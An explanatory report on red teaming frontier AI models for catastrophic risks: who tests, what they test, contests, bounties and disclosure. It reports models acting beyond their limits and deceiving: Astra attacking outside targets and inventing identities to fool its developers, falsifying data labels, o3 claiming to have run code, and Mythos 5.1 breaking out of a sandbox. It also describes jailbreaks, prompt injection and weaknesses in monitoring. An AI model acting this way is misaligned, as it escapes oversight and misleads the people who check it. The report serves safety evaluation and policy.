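# Red teaming frontier AI models for catastrophic risks: who takes part, what they can test, and how findings affect releases

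## What is red teaming for catastrophic risks?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) use it to look for many kinds of problems, from bigoted jokes to leaked personal data. Red teaming for catastrophic risks focuses on very large harms. Testers try to learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or manipulate people at scale, and whether its safeguards would prevent this. Developers do much of the testing themselves, but they also give access to some outsiders, who may know more about pathogens or network intrusion than anyone on the staff, and who have less of a stake in a good result.

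### From war games to GPT-4

The name "red teaming" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, kept the colours in the Cold War simulations it ran for the US government, with red standing for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, with independent evaluators playing the attacker against classified systems.

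Security specialists still distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a particular computer system. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that a red team in the older sense starts with the adversary and works out from there which weaknesses matter. The same approach is useful when testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a finding that it "helps" means little unless the testers specify who is building the weapon and what that person already knows.

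The first red teaming of language models mostly tried to elicit offensive text. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke its model and released 38,961 of their attacks. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another, Gopher, and collected roughly 500,000 that drew offensive replies. This kind of testing scales well because almost anyone can recognise an insult, whereas very few people can tell whether an answer about nerve agents is correct.

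OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training. It had already used outside testers earlier that year for its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). More than 50 experts took part in testing GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, as well as law, education and healthcare. They first tested an early version with few protections, then later versions with more.

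In *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of these testers for the Financial Times. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and, when the model was connected to outside sources of information, a place to have it made. OpenAI reported in the system card that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. This seems slightly at odds with White's account, but the difference may be that suggesting a compound falls well short of engineering one.

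The other results were mixed. On some weapons-related questions, GPT-4 saved testers several hours of research compared with ordinary search engines, but many of its answers were vague, impractical or wrong. It could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not. But the group could not train the model further for the task and never received the version that OpenAI released, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI also acknowledged that the testers it recruited tended to be highly educated and have ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably shaped what they looked for.

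### Four activities under one name

In a footnote to the same system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it was using "red team" loosely and was working on clearer terms to avoid "false assurances". Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises at AI companies and at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to publish afterwards. They argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The term is still used loosely, for at least four different activities.

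A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing those abilities: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account controls. Because refusals make abilities harder to measure, evaluators often ask for a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to answer every request.

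In a safeguard test, testers attack a model's safeguards to measure how well they hold up. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards across many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, found one that got past the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Expert probing is less formal. Specialists try tasks from their own field and judge how useful the model was. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts worked through their own scenarios from start to finish with a helpful-only model. They then scored how much it would help a novice and an expert like themselves. These scores were estimates of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task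 with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. The estimates were informed opinion. To measure uplift directly, a researcher has to watch people attempt a task with the model and without it.

The last activity is methodology review, in which outsiders check a developer's evidence instead of producing their own. It suits experiments that few others could afford to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see how far a malicious user might get. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the procedure on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. One limit of methodology review is that reviewers mostly judge experiments the developer chose to run.

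OpenAI now uses "red teaming" only for stress-testing safeguards and treats expert probing as something else. Common usage is much broader. The definition in *What is Red Teaming?*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, covers any structured probing for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI was about as broad. From here on, "red teaming" has the broad meaning, and "safeguard test" means red teaming in OpenAI's narrow sense.

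Majumdar and colleagues want an even broader scope. They argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in single models, and they want teams to also question a product's purpose, its design and the incentives of the company behind it. Microsoft's experience with GPT-4 gives their view some support. More than 20 of its in-house experts tested the raw model, and more than 50 later tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, in weekly rounds. The second group started with a list of known risks and still found new ones.

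### What a result can support

A result is evidence for a particular claim, whatever activity produced it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the usual claims into three types: what a model can do at its strongest, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it compares with other models.

To support a claim about the most a model can do, testers need good elicitation, which means drawing out the model's strongest performance. Much depends on the harness, meaning the tools, prompts, memory and control software around the model during a test. A model that loses its place halfway through a long task may finish it with a harness that saves progress and retries failed steps. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack skills, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts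 available. The token limit also affects results. When UK AISI raised it in a cyber range test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range, so a score like that is a lower bound on the model's ability. In its risk assessments, OpenAI likewise treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use.

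How much a safeguard test can show depends on how strong the testers' attacks were. If testers only typed in simple requests, a good result shows that the safeguards resist simple requests, but a determined expert might still get through. Comparing models fairly requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. The shared harness used for this can leave out features that a model needs to do its best, so even a fair ranking may understate what the models can do.

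It is easy to confuse what a model is able to do with what its safeguards allow. Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 questions about laboratory work with a dangerous virus, and both refuse all 100, so they look equally safe. The developers then lend the tester helpful-only versions, which are trained to answer rather than refuse. One answers 9 of the questions correctly and the other answers 83. Someone who broke through the first model's safeguards would gain very little. Only safeguards keep the second model from giving expert help to anyone who asks, and the tester has not yet tried to break them.

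One alarming answer does not prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity specialists, who began by defining what information would be dangerous, in what combination, and at what level of accuracy. Anthropic argued that doing real harm often requires combining many correct pieces of information. A model that gives one alarming answer and then gets the next step wrong may be of little use to an attacker.

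### Which risks count as catastrophic

Developers set the threshold for catastrophic harm in a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI has two such thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "severe harm" for anything that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to comply with Californian and European law, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident.

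Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI most closely tracks risks that meet five criteria. The potential harm must be large in scale, there must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and the capability involved must be measurable. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The criteria may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

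In biology, the main fear is that a model could give someone with only basic technical training enough help to create a known biological threat. A more remote fear is that it could help an expert create a new and worse threat.

In cybersecurity, the fear is that a model could find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended systems with little human help, allowing attackers to do far more at once. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at "Critical", the higher of its two danger levels.

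Persuasion, which the Governance Framework calls "harmful manipulation", covers influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to distort public opinion. OpenAI does not include it as a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework, and thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

### The stages of a release

Testing can happen at several points in a model's life. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the model at a given moment, and can measure how its abilities are growing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires keeping models in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from other systems, during this research stage. In the next stage, internal use, staff start working with the model while the company tests its behaviour and watches it closely.

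Most outside testers start work in the weeks or months before launch. They may receive anything from an early checkpoint with no safeguards to something close to the finished product, and the version they get limits what they can learn. Ahmad and colleagues point out that tests of an early version can reveal the underlying risk, but the results may be out of date once the developer has improved the model or added safeguards. After testing, the developer weighs the evidence against its safety framework and decides whether to release the model.

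At launch, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. System cards have become routine even for modest changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update to two models, has sections on jailbreaks, deceptive behaviour towards users, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

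After launch, the developer monitors use, investigates incidents and may test again. Under its Governance Framework, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether the risk report on its most capable models needs updating. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could aid crimes, told Murgia in 2023 that testing has to continue because "things behave differently once they're actually in use". She also wanted a public ledger of language model incidents, like those that exist for consumer fraud.

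## Which organisations and experts test models before release?

A small group of organisations does most of the outside testing that developers report. Some are government institutes, and others are non-profits or companies that specialise in one or two risks. Developers also recruit individual scientists and security experts for narrower jobs, such as writing test questions or trying out a model in their own field.

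### Government institutes

UK AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its many cyber tests include two cyber ranges and 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. One range simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to break into, and the other simulates an industrial control system. UK AISI gives rival developers' models the same tasks. On expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced a newer range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in.

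UK AISI also tests whether models misbehave when nobody asks them to. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, UK AISI built a new test based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. Researchers gave Astra a very hard hacking exercise in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by submitting malicious code to an outside project or inventing identities to deceive its developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Other language models simulated all the tools, so no real project was harmed.

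The institute knew less about whether monitoring would catch such behaviour. It found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. The institute had limited testing time and could not complete the tests in which Astra would work through longer tasks on its own.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In November 2025 OpenAI listed both institutes among its partners. The main text of the GPT-6 Astra card does not list CAISI among the outside testers, but CAISI may still have tested the model, since an institute can give its findings to a developer privately.

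CAISI has also tested Chinese models. It can test open-weight models without an invitation from the developer because anyone can download them, but this testing comes too late to affect the release. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

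Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and several other countries have set up their own institutes. In a joint exercise led by Singapore in 2025, some of them tested two open-weight models in ten languages, again after the models had been released.

### Non-profits and companies

METR, a non-profit, grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4. It is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI used this measure for GPT-5. METR has also tested how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 can do AI research. Its results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model was well below the level of the company's own engineers.

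Apollo Research tests models for strategic deception and sabotage. It tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six artificial situations designed to bring out such behaviour. In one, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was probably being tested and Apollo had only three days.

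Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for inspecting model behaviour, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and found that the model often claimed to have run code it had no means of running.

SecureBio is a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Its virologists question models by hand, and it maintains benchmarks for laboratory knowledge, longer computational tasks and whether models refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares the model with human experts and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. SecureBio also supplies test questions to developers. OpenAI uses 322 of its virology questions in its own assessments, so some of OpenAI's internal evidence on biology depends on SecureBio's work.

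Irregular, a security company, does the equivalent testing for cyber risks. Its largest test suite has 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest group. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Testers need staff who can verify such flaws and report them safely to the software's makers.

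Gray Swan, another company, specialises in attacks on the models themselves. For GPT-6 Astra it drew on 1,810 prompt injection attacks collected through its online arena. Given 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. They combined human attackers with automated methods, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. A failed attack by one of the best teams in the world would be strong evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak, but OpenAI did not name the organisations, so a reader of the card can't tell how good they were. Anthropic has been similarly vague at times. It reported that an outside "partner" saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached,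 an incident the company rated as low severity.

Sequitur Research, one of the newer groups joining the field, tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms as stand-ins (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

### Who tested what

The table sets out the outside tests of GPT-6 Astra, with some tests of other recent OpenAI and Anthropic models for comparison.

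| Model | Outside tester | What it tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Unprompted attacks, sabotage of safety research, skills that could defeat monitoring | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biological capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Offensive cyber capabilities | OpenAI |
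| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Resistance to prompt injection | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four unnamed organisations | Jailbreaks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Biological capabilities and safeguards | SecureBio |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Sequitur Research | Simulated laboratory automation | Turner |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Attack on a simulated company network (published after release) | AISI |
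| Mythos 5 | METR | AI research ability | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | One unnamed partner | Not specified; saw the model break out of a sandbox | Anthropic |

Some of the same organisations also test Google's models. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google said it had given UK AISI early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo and two security companies, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

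GPT-6 Astra had unusually broad outside testing, but gaps remained. The main text of its system card includes no outside test of whether the model could speed up AI research, one of the three risks OpenAI tracks most closely. OpenAI concluded from five of its own evaluations that Astra was below the danger threshold for this risk. It had commissioned outside work on the subject for GPT-5.

Chemical weapons also got little attention. OpenAI uses its biological results as an indicator of chemical risk, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe, so SecureBio's tests had to serve as evidence about both. None of the named groups tested whether Astra could manipulate people at scale.

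### How developers choose individual experts

OpenAI starts with the risks it wants to examine and then looks for people who know about them. Its staff choose the initial topics because they have seen the early test results and know how the model was built. For each topic, they try to write down a hypothesis about what might go wrong, who might cause it and who would be harmed. Outside experts can then narrow or widen the list of topics. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI recruited scientists and security experts to test GPT-4, but for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more interested in people who knew about misinformation and bias in pictures.

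This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but if the company's staff don't think of a risk at the start, they may not recruit the person who would have spotted it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend varying testers' profession, education, gender, age, location and language, which may help.

In September 2023 OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts it could call on. It sought people in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law, linguistics and child safety, and told applicants that some members might work as little as five to ten hours a year. In December 2024 it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its o3 models so they could develop their own tests before launch.

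The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has the best published figures on who takes part. OpenAI reported using more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. GPT-4o could hold spoken conversations, so a wide range of accents and languages was especially useful. The main text of the GPT-6 Astra card has no comparable figures.

Specialists also do much work that doesn't involve attacking a model. Some take the tests themselves, which gives a human score to compare with the model's. On SecureBio's virology questions, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. Scientists with PhDs also took two of OpenAI's own tests on laboratory procedures, 19 for one and 12 for the other. Other specialists supply data that no model can have seen in training. For GPT-6.2 Astra, seven academics gave OpenAI 21 unpublished experimental results to test whether the model would predict them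 correctly.

A few outside experts also influence which test scores OpenAI treats as concerning. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced three new tests of whether a model might help an expert design a novel pathogen. It acknowledged that it was difficult to decide what score should cause concern, and based its provisional thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. With so few people consulted, a different group might have set different thresholds, but Astra scored far enough below all three that a modest change would have made no difference.

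### Who is missing, and how few can do the work

The named organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra come from Britain, the United States and Israel. This matters more for some tests than for others. A narrow group of virologists can measure a model's knowledge of how to grow a virus fairly well, because the answers are the same everywhere. A narrow group is a bigger problem when testing safeguards, because a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in a language that featured less in its safety training, and a team that works only in English would miss this. Local knowledge matters even more in testing for political manipulation.

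*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposed six requirements for outside scrutiny (ASPIRE): access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Current practice meets some of these much better than others.

The testers do well at actively looking for problems instead of working through a checklist. UK AISI designed its test of unprompted attacks around things models had recently done. SecureBio noticed that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched off, had almost stopped refusing one type of dangerous request, an unexpected change from earlier models. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version. The testers also have strong expertise in biology and cybersecurity, but expertise is thinner in subjects the named groups did not cover.

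The testing of GPT-6 Astra was only partly proportionate to the model's risk. OpenAI arranged many tests, but Apollo had three days, which seems short for a model at the "Critical" level.

Resources are probably the requirement furthest from being met. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It got updated versions on 6 November and had one more week to finish its report, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Few outside groups could afford the computing power OpenAI used for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, which was equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip.

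Access varies from tester to tester and from model to model. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use an older model for part of its comparison. SecureBio kept control of its methods, but developers still choose their testers and often pay them, which may limit the testers' independence.

The pool is also small. METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular were the main names in OpenAI's account of its outside testing in late 2025, and three of the four tested GPT-6 Astra the following year. OpenAI sees an advantage in this for jailbreak testing, because teams that return for several launches learn its policies and refine their attacks. But the same people may keep missing the same things. These testers would be hard to replace. A new biology tester would need virologists, a set of unpublished questions and security good enough to handle a model that answers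 every request. OpenAI has called for more investment in qualified assessors, but new groups are unlikely to appear as quickly as its models. It released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks.

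## What part do civil-society groups and the public play?

A few people outside this small circle join a developer's network of experts. Others attend public events, enter contests, look for jailbreaks to earn a reward (a bounty), or test a released model without asking anyone. Some belong to civil-society groups, meaning non-profits, campaign groups and academic centres independent of both government and the AI companies.

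### Expert networks

Joining a developer's network is probably an outsider's best chance of seeing a model before release. OpenAI sought members for its Red Teaming Network from well beyond the sciences, so someone from a charity could apply. But OpenAI vets members, who join as individuals. It also decides which projects to commission and which members to use, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). A member worried about a risk outside those projects may never get to test for it. The public learns what members found mainly from OpenAI's system cards.

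Personal contacts may matter too. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its access programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing back. This evidence is informal and comes from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues.

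### Public events

The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it with White House support. Mislove, an official in the White House science office, called it the first public red-teaming event of its kind (Mislove, 2023). Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models.

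Anyone at the Defcon conference could try to break one of the models. Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. GPT-4's outside testers had each spent far longer than 50 minutes. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, which is about 74 each.

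The tasks dealt with false information, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). These subjects suited participants who had less than an hour, but the exercise could reveal little about weapons. The organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, according to Crouse's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023), and published their own findings the following year. The results were therefore more useful to policymakers than to anyone deciding whether to release a particular model.

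The organisers changed the format in 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the second event as "less flashy and more procedural" (CSET, 2024). Participants wrote structured reports of flaws instead of collecting single prompts that produced bad answers, and the setting was closer to a real evaluation. This was an improvement because a developer can do much more with a documented, repeatable flaw than with one strange answer.

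### Open contests

OpenAI gave outsiders far more access in its gpt-oss contest. On 5 August 2025 it released the model in two sizes and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in the smaller one. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI wanted researchers, developers and hobbyists to take part, and that the smaller model could run on most desktop computers with 16 GB of memory. Entrants had the entire model on their own machines, so they did not need an account that OpenAI could suspend.

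According to *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI* (Weedon, 2025), OpenAI wanted participants to find vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. Its list included deception, leaking data through tools, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored ("reward hacking"), and deliberately doing badly on tests ("sandbagging"). OpenAI did not ask participants to test whether gpt-oss could help make a weapon, which it had already studied with outside reviewers.

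OpenAI's red-teaming challenge on gpt-oss drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German research centre whose team did well. Holistic AI, a company among the winners, said the judges picked ten top submissions. The prize-winning teams then presented their work at a workshop where researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

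All of this came too late to affect the release, and OpenAI could not take back copies that people had already downloaded. The contest could still help with later models, since OpenAI said it could turn each new issue into a reusable test. Weedon wanted the company to also publish which findings led to changes and which were only documented.

Gray Swan's contests cover many developers' models at once. In a spring 2025 contest with UK AISI, the company hid the names of 22 models and challenged entrants to make them carry out 44 kinds of harmful action. Gray Swan (2025) reported that entrants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, and won $171,800 in total. Contests like this can affect later releases. When Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, it used attacks from its online arena. The company relaunched the arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026,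 *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Bounties

Bounties for biological safeguards have much tighter rules. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models. It also raised the prize for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants must have a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience. Anyone OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

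To win the bounty described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a tester had to find one prompt that, starting from an empty chat, would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI also invited people from its own list of trusted biology testers. A similar OpenAI bounty on GPT-5 had ten questions (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI's July announcement gave the reward for a universal jailbreak but not the outcome of either round, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether anyone has found one. A winner could not have described the jailbreak publicly, because the NDA covered every prompt, answer and finding.

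Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted testers get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its current safeguards. They may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Testers sometimes see safeguards before launch, as in May 2025, when Anthropic gave them early access to a new set of filters.

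In a week-long Anthropic challenge in February 2025, 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a demo of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by safeguards, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000 for jailbreaks, at least one of them universal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak (Insurance Journal, 2026). Within days, the US government cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak that worked only for certain cyber tasks. Both findings can be true, because a bounty for universal jailbreaks doesn't rule out narrower ones.

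OpenAI has a more open programme for other kinds of misuse, the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026). It covers problems that could cause real harm but don't count as conventional security flaws. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and it keeps biological risks for private campaigns. OpenAI will pay much more for some conventional flaws, and in November it raised the top reward in its security programme to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026).

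### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and some organisations do this systematically. In July 2026, researchers at the networking company Cisco got past major chatbots' safeguards on biological weapons questions within five turns of conversation. They succeeded in up to 88% of attempts, and no model resisted completely, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026).

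The same month, FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, published a more encouraging result for two developers. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. FAR.AI was looking for reliable attacks, which are harder to find than a single forbidden answer, and this may explain part of the difference from Cisco's result. But a few days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that someone else had a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

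A tester who finds something serious may struggle to get the developer's attention. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and others before release, has found that developers listen to well-connected groups but still dispute how severe a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

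Some civil-society groups grade the companies instead of testing their models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks a panel of experts to score developers' safety practices. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in the institute's summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, which signifies "little external input" among other faults. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

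### Who decides which harms count

In nearly all of these exercises, the developer or organiser chooses the harm and outsiders then look for it. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to this arrangement in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. The research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance collaborated on the work, which drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events.

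Singh and colleagues object mainly that the public gets to test only systems that companies have already built. By then, the company has decided what the product is for and which behaviour counts as a failure. They ask whether the public in red-teaming events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They think the events help teach people how models fail, but they want members of the public to take part much earlier, and they want everyday experience of harm to inform what level of safety people can reasonably expect. They also want red teams to examine the organisation behind a model and the society around it, because accidents in other fields often have causes beyond the technology.

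In a related criticism of the gpt-oss contest, Weedon argues that OpenAI's interest in new vulnerabilities and "determined attackers" could draw attention away from familiar problems, such as models that work worse in some languages. This is a fair worry about how a company divides its safety budget, but it isn't an argument against testing for weapons risks. An unlikely event that could kill thousands may deserve a large share of the budget even if nobody has been hurt yet.

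Developers have good reasons to prefer vetted specialists when the information is dangerous. Biological test questions could show an attacker what to look for, and a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it. An open contest on biological weapons would give any participant the material most useful to an attacker.

These positions mostly concern different decisions, so combining them is easier than it looks. People can judge whether a safety framework should start at 50 deaths or at thousands, or whether a developer should commission outside tests of manipulation, without reading dangerous answers. Members of the public could help make such decisions, and vetted specialists could then do the hazardous testing. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by inviting comments from civil society on its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale considers how much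 ability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover, according to Quartz (2026). However, Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners before asking anyone else to comment.

The conflict over secrecy is harder to resolve. If NDAs cover every result indefinitely, the public can't find out whether a developer dealt with the harms it was asked to consider. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a compromise in which NDAs would still protect harmful outputs and full prompts, but testers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or had enough time to do so. Testers could also warn governments, and other developers whose models had the same weakness. This would protect the dangerous details about as well as the current terms do.

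### What independent testers risk

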